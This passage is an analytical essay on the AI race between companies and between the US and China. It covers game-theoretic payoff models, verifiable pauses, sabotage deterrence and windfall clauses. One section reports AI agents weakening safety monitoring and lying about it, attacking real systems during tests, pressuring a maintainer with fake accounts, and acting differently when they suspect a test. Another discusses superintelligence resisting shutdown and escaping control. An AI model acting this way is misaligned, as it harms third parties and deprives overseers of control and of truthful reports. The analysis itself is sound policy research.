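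Anthropic's training delay is a better test because it wasn't a response to an incident. The company postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model.) It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

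Anthropic kept running its smaller experiments, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Better security protects the company's lead as well as the public, because a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. Still, Anthropic accepted a loss of time without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which a player in the simple prisoner's dilemma would never do. A company that can choose its level of safety, like the teams in the 2013 model, might accept such a loss if it were ahead.

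Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. We can't judge from one morning's trading what the delay is worth, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### Safety that pays for itself

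Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence, he adds. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

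Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some outside support. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and notes that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These companies were imitating a step toward more safety. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because the strictest promises concerned capabilities that no company had yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their promises more conditional as those capabilities came closer.

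Some safety research has also improved the product and sped up the race. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, a technique that grew partly out of work on alignment. Raters preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose success did much to start the present commercial race.

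Rivalry threatens some precautions much more than others. A company can profit from making its models reliable, obedient and hard to steal. It has much less to gain from waiting, from showing outsiders its research or from holding back a model that would speed up its own work. Anthropic made waiting conditional on its rivals, and it limited what METR could publish. Its trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is a small example of an unprofitable precaution.

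### Is the United States giving up safety to beat China?

Governments can trade safety for speed by removing rules or by declining to make them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A month later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration openly wanted to win, but it also favoured deregulation in industries without such a race.

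The administration didn't stay out of the way for long. Axios describes how the disclosure of Mythos's abilities in April 2026 pushed it into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". The United States also hasn't always acted as if a small lead over China would decide everything. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are useful for training AI, to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it expected whoever built superintelligence first to dominate the world.

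American companies and officials still cite China as a main reason for not slowing down. Amodei calls for a slower pace but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The strength of this argument depends partly on whether China is trying to build superintelligence first or to put AI to use as widely as possible.

### What China says it wants

China's most specific AI targets are for how widely the technology is used. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It calls for AI devices, agents and other applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be oriented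 toward applications.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race for decisive dominance through AI. China's chip policy supports this view. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That order makes more sense for a government that wants its own chip industry and can wait for it than for one that believes a few months could decide who rules the world. Leading Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which helps AI spread but gives away much of the advantage of having built them.

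Some evidence also supports the other reading. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence or merely general-purpose AI. Some company leaders have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described artificial general intelligence as the company's goal, and in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

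William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think that widespread use of AI could lead to general intelligence. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they describe how the city is building AI into its factories, commerce and public administration, where the systems can learn from real-world data. If they are right, plans like AI Plus don't rule out Chinese interest in more powerful AI.

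On balance, the documents show a government that wants to be a leader in AI and is mostly pursuing economic growth and self-reliance, not a state-led rush to superintelligence. But published plans would probably not reveal a secret project, and a government can change its priorities much faster than it can build chip factories. The aims of Chinese companies also matter, because a company could build a dangerous system while its government was focused on economic growth.

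### How far behind is China?

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap can be wider for particular abilities, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

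These figures compare models that the public can use. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so China's best open model is more than three months behind the true frontier. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. A gap measured in months also doesn't show how fast models are improving. If the leaders are improving twice as fast as before, a three-month gap represents as much progress as a six-month gap used to.

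An American pause would slow China down too, to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. Followers can learn from a leader's published research and train their own models on the answers that the leader's models give. If Chinese companies carried on at the same speed, a six-week delay by every American company would halve a three-month lead, which is why a lead this short seems to support those who say that America can't risk a pause.

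The short lead also makes racing less rewarding, because the leader has only months to use its advantage before a rival can catch up. People who think a lead of a few months is worth great risks usually assume that AI will soon improve so fast that those months would give the leader an enormous advantage.

China's aims affect which payoff table applies. If the Chinese government would be content with widespread, useful AI, the United States may face a rival that is prepared to pause. In a trust dilemma, the United States would then do better by pausing too. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, they will race anyway, and China may conclude that it has to race too.

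### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that the estimates were far too high, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their figure to at most 25 launchers, which was still several times the real number.

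The analysts had mainly confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it had decided to build. It had the factories for hundreds of missiles, but its first model was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders chose to make only a few while they waited for a better one. Khrushchev's boasts concealed that choice. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates.

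The United States kept building up its arsenal after it learned that the gap with the Soviet Union was imaginary. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union could still have expanded its small force, so the United States had insured itself against that. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and had overtaken the American total by the early 1970s.

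The comparison between the 1950s and AI is strongest when it concerns a rival's intentions. China has the engineers, the companies and much of the computing power that a race to superintelligence would need, and observers can easily mistake that capacity for a decision to race. As in the 1950s, some of the people who warn about the rival would benefit if the government believed them. AI companies can use the Chinese threat to argue for lighter regulation, public support or limits on foreign competitors.

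The comparison with the missile gap is weaker for capability. Americans in 1958 couldn't inspect Soviet missiles, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, so Americans are unlikely to be badly wrong about China's public models. They also believed in 1958 that they were behind in missiles, whereas now they know they are ahead in AI and fear that China will catch up. That fear has a real basis, because the gap is a few months.

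The American missile race also would not have continued without the Soviet Union, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still compete with one another for customers, staff and investment if China gave up AI tomorrow. Better intelligence about Beijing could remove one argument against slowing them down, but they would still have reasons to hurry. That intelligence would also be harder to obtain than a count of missiles, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the people inside are training or whether their government has told them to build a superintelligence.

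## Would the first to build superintelligence control the outcome?

A rival that is a few months behind is a reason to hurry only if a lead of a few months matters a great deal. People who want America to race argue that such a lead could be decisive, because whoever builds superintelligence first would determine what happens next. For that to be true, the winner would have to control both its rivals and its own superintelligence.

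### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that the first to build superintelligence would control the outcome in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness published in June 2024. He starts with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI were rapidly improving itself, a few months might be enough.

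He thinks this advantage would overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

Aschenbrenner also argues that it matters who the rival is, because a dictator with superintelligence could police a country with robots that never mutiny, so the dictatorship might never end. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but he expects them to make an all-out effort once they understand the stakes. He thinks they could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms.

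Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of losing control seriously. He says the leader may have to delay for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to safety research. A country could do that with a two-year lead but not a two-month one, so he wants the United States to build a large lead now so that it can "cash in" part of it later.

More recent defenders add that a lost lead may be lost for good. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that the United States could have caught up in missiles during the Cold War by making more of them. But a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, he says, because better AI helps to build better AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorses President Trump's view that whoever wins in AI wins altogether.

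The safety argument is the strongest of these because it should appeal both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who want it. But it works only if the leader is far enough ahead to delay without being overtaken. If China is only three months behind, a six-month delay would be twice as long as the American lead. The leader must also be willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would make safety an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

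Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, responds to the first problem by arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how fast a country can go. If that is right, the United States could slow down now and still speed up later. That supports keeping the advantage in chips but weakens the case for rushing out the next model. RAND takes a similar middle position in a strategy paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go, RAND advises the United States to preserve its advantage while paying for safety research, ways to verify agreements and plans for emergencies.

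### How large a lead would be enough?

The first to build superintelligence might not be able to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask us to imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. The Gulf War was more like the first case, because the two sides' military technology was decades apart.

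They give several reasons why a gap that wide may be hard to open. Advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it, and a follower can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Turning a better AI into weapons also takes factories and time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances.

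The usual argument that the first to build superintelligence would control the outcome relies on an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then put the leader many levels ahead before anyone could copy or steal its latest system, and AI might also help the leader secure its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen. But they point out that the leader has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that control becomes harder to keep as development speeds up.

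Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions most likely to give the winner a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to keep up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump. In a sudden jump, methods of control that worked on the last system may fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Advocates of racing therefore rely on the scenario in which the winner is most likely to lose control. Their position could still be consistent, since a method of control might happen to work across the whole jump, but they need to assume the same takeoff speed when they estimate the benefits of winning and the risk of losing control.

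A lead also helps with safety only if the leader can tell when to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the newest system's capabilities stay within the range that safety research can handle. Much safety research consists of tests for whether a system has exceeded that range, and these tests are much less useful to a developer that will carry on whatever the results.

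### Would a rival let the leader finish?

The larger the prize, the more reason a rival has to stop the leader from getting it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, then China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. China might attack data centres or chip factories, with hackers or missiles, and would have to do so before the project was finished.

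They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but the electricity use, construction and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the United States won't have much of a lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

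Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Strikes on data centres might not stop a programme for long, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could adopt countermeasures. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm Beijing as much as those missiles alarmed Washington. Even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

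The doubts about war are reasonable, but they add little support to the case for racing. If Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence enough to fight over it, they probably aren't trying hard to build it first either.

### Who in the winning country would be in charge?

Even if a country gets through the race without a war and its AI obeys orders, somebody has to give those orders. Katzke and Futerman observe that this could be one company, the head of a project or part of the security services, and that the power to overwhelm a foreign army would also make a coup at home much easier. Just as we expect soldiers to refuse illegal orders, a superintelligence would need principles that its operators couldn't override. Working out these principles is a job for lawyers, philosophers and legislatures as well as engineers, and a secret, hurried project would leave most of them out.

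In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would let its owners crush opposition, and that he hopes the American constitutional tradition will hold. But constitutional checks work partly because no one person or office can overpower all the others, and superintelligence could give one of them that power. Even if America won the race, the democracy that is supposed to make its victory preferable might not survive.

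### When winning is worth no more than losing

Whether the winner could control its AI also affects which game the competitors are playing. Suppose a state values controlling a superintelligence at 100, a world in which nobody has built one at 60, and a world in which its rival controls one at 0. Suppose also that losing control is exactly as bad as the rival's victory, an assumption that favours racing. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. Only the chance that the winner loses control of its AI varies in the table.

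| Chance of losing control | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Above 40%, a state would rather have joint restraint than race alone, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. In the last row, the winner gets 0 and so does the loser. Racing can't help a state there whatever its rival does, and it does harm if the rival would have paused. (Both racing is still an equilibrium in the technical sense, because a state that stops alone is no better off, but neither state has any reason to prefer it.)

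If losing control is worse than defeat, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a lower chance of losing control. The threshold is 20% if losing control is worth −100, and 4% if it is worth −900.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races to build superintelligence while fearing extinction. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

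If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the United States should instead hold back once it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. The example also treats China's decision as fixed. If American restraint would cut the chance that China builds from 20% to below 10%, the United States should hold back even if it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

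Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma in three steps, starting with the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind:

| What the payoffs include | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' assumptions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Greater risks from racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
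| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Tie against a pausing rival |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

The risks in the second row include nuclear instability, misuse of an obedient AI, a gradual transfer of power to machines and an AI that seizes power. Safety research that makes AI obedient would address only the risk of an AI seizing power. Including all these risks lowers the payoff when both sides race but gives neither a reason to stop, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract them only in that case. But a lone racer can lose control too. Subtracting 2 points from the payoff for racing alone as well would turn the second row into a trust dilemma, even without any doubts about the decisive advantage or any benefits from cooperation.

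The order of the payoffs matters more to them than the numbers, which they didn't estimate from data. If we take the numbers in the last row at face value, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to pause. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for pausing alone, which lowers the threshold to 11%.

### The most optimistic competitor sets the pace

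If everyone agreed that the winner would lose control, nobody would have a reason to race. But a single competitor that expects to keep control may be enough to start one.

Suppose five hypothetical competitors value the outcomes as above, with loss of control at −100, so each would build alone if it put the risk below 20%. They disagree about the risk today, but all think a year of safety research would reduce it by a quarter. The last column shows how long each would want everyone to wait for the risk to fall to 20%.

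| Competitor | Estimate of the risk today | Preferred wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | None |
| B | 22% | 4 months |
| C | 30% | 17 months |
| D | 38% | 27 months |
| E | 50% | 38 months |

A starts at once, and the other four must choose between racing and letting A win. Even E joins, because it thinks A would lose control half the time, which makes standing aside worth −50 to it. If E has an even chance of overtaking A, racing is worth −25. Each actor's chance of winning shrinks as others join, but a small chance is still better for each of them than none. So all five race, although four of them wanted to wait and one thinks the race is as likely as not to end in disaster.

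The average estimate is 30%. If the five had acted on it together, they would have waited 17 months. If 30% is also the true risk, A's optimism raises the danger they face from 20% to 30%.

This can happen even if nobody is biased. Suppose the true risk is 30% and each competitor's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Any one competitor has a 16% chance of putting the risk below 20%, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%. With ten competitors, it is 82%. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, worsens as the number of competitors grows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes working toward artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were far behind the leading developers, so the small number of leading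 developers is a better measure of how strong the curse is today.

A might be right, because it may know something about its own methods that the others don't. But if A has seen only the same evidence as everyone else, it should be more worried when four other competitors are more worried than it is. A has reason to distrust what they tell it, though, because a rival that wants to catch up would want A to think the danger is great.

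Different beliefs could break up a moratorium in the same way. Roussel and colleagues leave this case to later work, but their formulas can be applied to it. In the earlier example with two equal states, a state will race whatever the other does if it thinks losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good. A rival that thinks losing control would be five times as bad would otherwise have kept to a moratorium, but it will race in response.

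Safety research can spread from the most successful developer to the rest. No state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to keep control has a reason to share the method. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful, and a company might prefer to keep it to itself. The method would also have to exist before the most optimistic competitor was ready to build a superintelligence.

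### How well do developers control the AI they have now?

Several incidents in 2026 gave competitors new evidence about control. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, by Fortune's count, most of them from May or June. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on OpenAI's hacking incident in July, among other evidence, for their statement that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI thought the cause might just be excessive persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

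Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. People were partly at fault, but Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

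These cases show that developers can't yet rely on instructions or isolated test environments to keep an agent within bounds. We can't infer from them how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many runs went well, and the published cases include only those that somebody noticed. They also don't show that AI systems want power, since most of the behaviour looks like an agent pursuing its assigned task too hard.

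People also managed to stop these systems. OpenAI paused its training after the July incident, and Anthropic investigated its own models afterwards. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to differ in this respect. Almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off, and it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also foresee a security dilemma between people and machines, in which each side fears that the other will act first. No incident in 2026 tested whether people could stop a system much more capable than they were. The 2026 incidents are a reason to doubt a competitor that puts the risk close to zero because its current methods work well, but they don't establish whether the right figure for superintelligence is 10% or 50%.

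Better behaviour in newer models would not settle whether developers can control them either. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. An optimistic developer can take the lower rate as a sign that control is improving, while a pessimistic one can suspect that the models have become better at recognising tests and will behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

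## Which rules or agreements would change the incentives?

A competitor that expects to control its own superintelligence has no reason of its own to wait, and evidence may not change that expectation soon. But a rule could give even this competitor a reason to wait. The argument that competitors must race depends on five premises, and people have proposed ways to make each one false.

### A pause that each side can check

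The fifth premise is that no binding agreement is available. Inspections might let a state respond to the other side's cheating early enough that the cheater would not benefit, even though they don't create an authority that could punish violations.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. With his numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, and 7% if both stop for two years and use the time for safety research. (This assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger for both. If it can't, the two-year pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the follower, which does less safety research, has yet to finish.)

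Either country could restart in secret. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Because copying slows as the gap shrinks, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

If both countries honour a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast from the outset and catch the leader in 8.6 months instead of 12. One that starts after two years would need only 5.7 months. By then the leader has about half as long to discover a breach and restart, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

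Suppose each country values the pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successfully cheating with a secret advance at 3.2. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it resumes development, and the two are back in a race. If the probability of discovery is *q*, cheating has an expected value of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so keeping to the pause is the better choice once *q* reaches 32%.

Inspectors in the model find a breach at a random moment, so they must work harder to have a 32% chance of finding one when the window is shorter. Inspections that reach this level cost each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. Each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so the agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9.

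| Cost of inspections | Shortest window the countries can afford to police | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Half Gan's main figure | 3.4 months | To month 31.8 |
| Gan's main figure | 6.9 months | To month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | It can't start |

In the top row, the limit comes from the planned length of the pause. After month 31.8, a 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement in the middle row holds only until month 10.9.

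Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration, and he says no evidence guides some of them. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appears in every version of the model in which the countries have any time to respond. Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader, is six months behind, and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months, so an agreement can't start unless inspections are cheaper.

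Deterrence in this model also means only that cheating brings no net gain on average. At a 32% chance of discovery, about two breaches in three succeed. Even if the countries spent their whole gain on inspections at the start, the chance would rise only to 49%. A government that thought it would lose its independence after another country's successful breach might not accept those odds.

The threat to restart doesn't work if a race is too dangerous. Gan's main example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%. If the risk is 80%, as in the scenario he starts from, a leader that discovers a breach would rather let its rival get ahead than race. The rival knows this, so inspections don't deter it from breaking the agreement. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat to work, but at the main inspection cost the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

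Countries could make a pause agreement last longer by also committing to equal amounts of safety research and verifying that it is done. The pause is then worth more to both, which makes cheating less tempting and inspections easier to justify. If the research reduces risk by a plausible amount, the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Inspectors may also learn things that a country wants to hide. Gan leaves out this risk, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that inspections can show whether a state has broken its promise but can't give the state a reason to keep complying. For example, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international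 inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

### Threatening to destroy a rival's project

Without a treaty, states could also threaten to wreck any project that comes too close to superintelligence. This would weaken the second premise, that being first is worth much more than being second, because a state gains nothing from a lead that its rival will destroy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state would begin with covert sabotage of a rival's training runs and could go on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

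Sabotage needn't be certain to work to make restraint the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3, an attack that would cut the 4 to 2 needs only a better than even chance of success. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side must be able to see the other's project and have the means to damage it. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. Unlike the United States and China, neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

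Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better security for AI projects would make the standoff more dangerous. If projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat to them would be a missile strike. States would then have to choose between tolerating a rival's project and risking a war.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario meant to make destruction possible without a war. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI is as capable as the best human experts, and continue to superintelligence in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries would track down about 98.5% of existing chips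 and move them to data centres that both could audit.

Each country would also put its computing power where the other could destroy it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes this arrangement, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If either country discovered a breach by the other, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

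Plan A needs this threat because it restricts software while the supply of chips keeps growing. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the agreement broke down, the countries would face a much faster race than the one they had postponed.

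At that speed, inspectors who needed several days to notice a breach could be too late. They would also lack a signal as clear as a missile on a radar screen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, compares the situation to nuclear deterrence in which a panel of quarrelling experts had to decide whether anyone had launched. The untracked 1.5% of chips is a slower danger. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, but *Additional research for Plan A*, by the plan's authors, acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

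Forethought's most serious objection is that a state might not carry out its threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could leave them alone and race. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation is useful because it keeps each side from striking. Here the same fear would keep China from enforcing the agreement. Enforcement could also leave China further behind. By 2040 it would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries were reduced to their protected reserves of chips. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of their physical economies.

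As one remedy, Forethought considers letting AI systems order the destruction without human approval. A rival could then no longer count on hesitation, but a false alarm might ruin both economies before anyone could stop it. A state might also trigger the destruction for other purposes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. A co-author of the plan replied that openness and deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle their disputes case by case, and invited better proposals.

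Forethought leans toward stopping the growth of computing power at first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, that would also stop the window from shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing power grows. The drawback is that software is easier to steal than chips, so secret projects would benefit more from the permitted progress. Forethought also thinks that capabilities gained from more computing power are probably safer, because developers can use larger models whose reasoning people can still read. But a government can lift a limit on chips later, while it will be very reluctant to destroy data centres it has already built.

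### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a windfall clause, competitors promise in advance that whoever wins will give away part of any enormous profit. Like sabotage, this would keep being first from being worth much more than being second, but it would do so by making losing better rather than winning worse.

Bova and colleagues add such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives a share *τ* of the prize to good causes, and *d* measures how much value the competitors think the prize loses when the winner gives it away. At *d* = 0 a donated pound is as good to them as one they keep, and at *d* = 1 it is worth nothing. Both winners and losers value the donations, so there is less difference between winning and losing. The competitors behave as if their enmity, *e*, had shrunk to

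*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

Suppose teams A and B from the earlier example have an enmity of 1 and a public gap of 0.4. Without a clause, A's safety and expected payoff are both 0.4, and B's payoff is 0. If *d* is 0.2 and both teams promise 65% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.4 and A can take full precautions without losing the race. A's payoff rises to 0.87 and B's to 0.52. An agreement on full safety alone would have left B with nothing, so the clause gives the weaker team a reason to sign.

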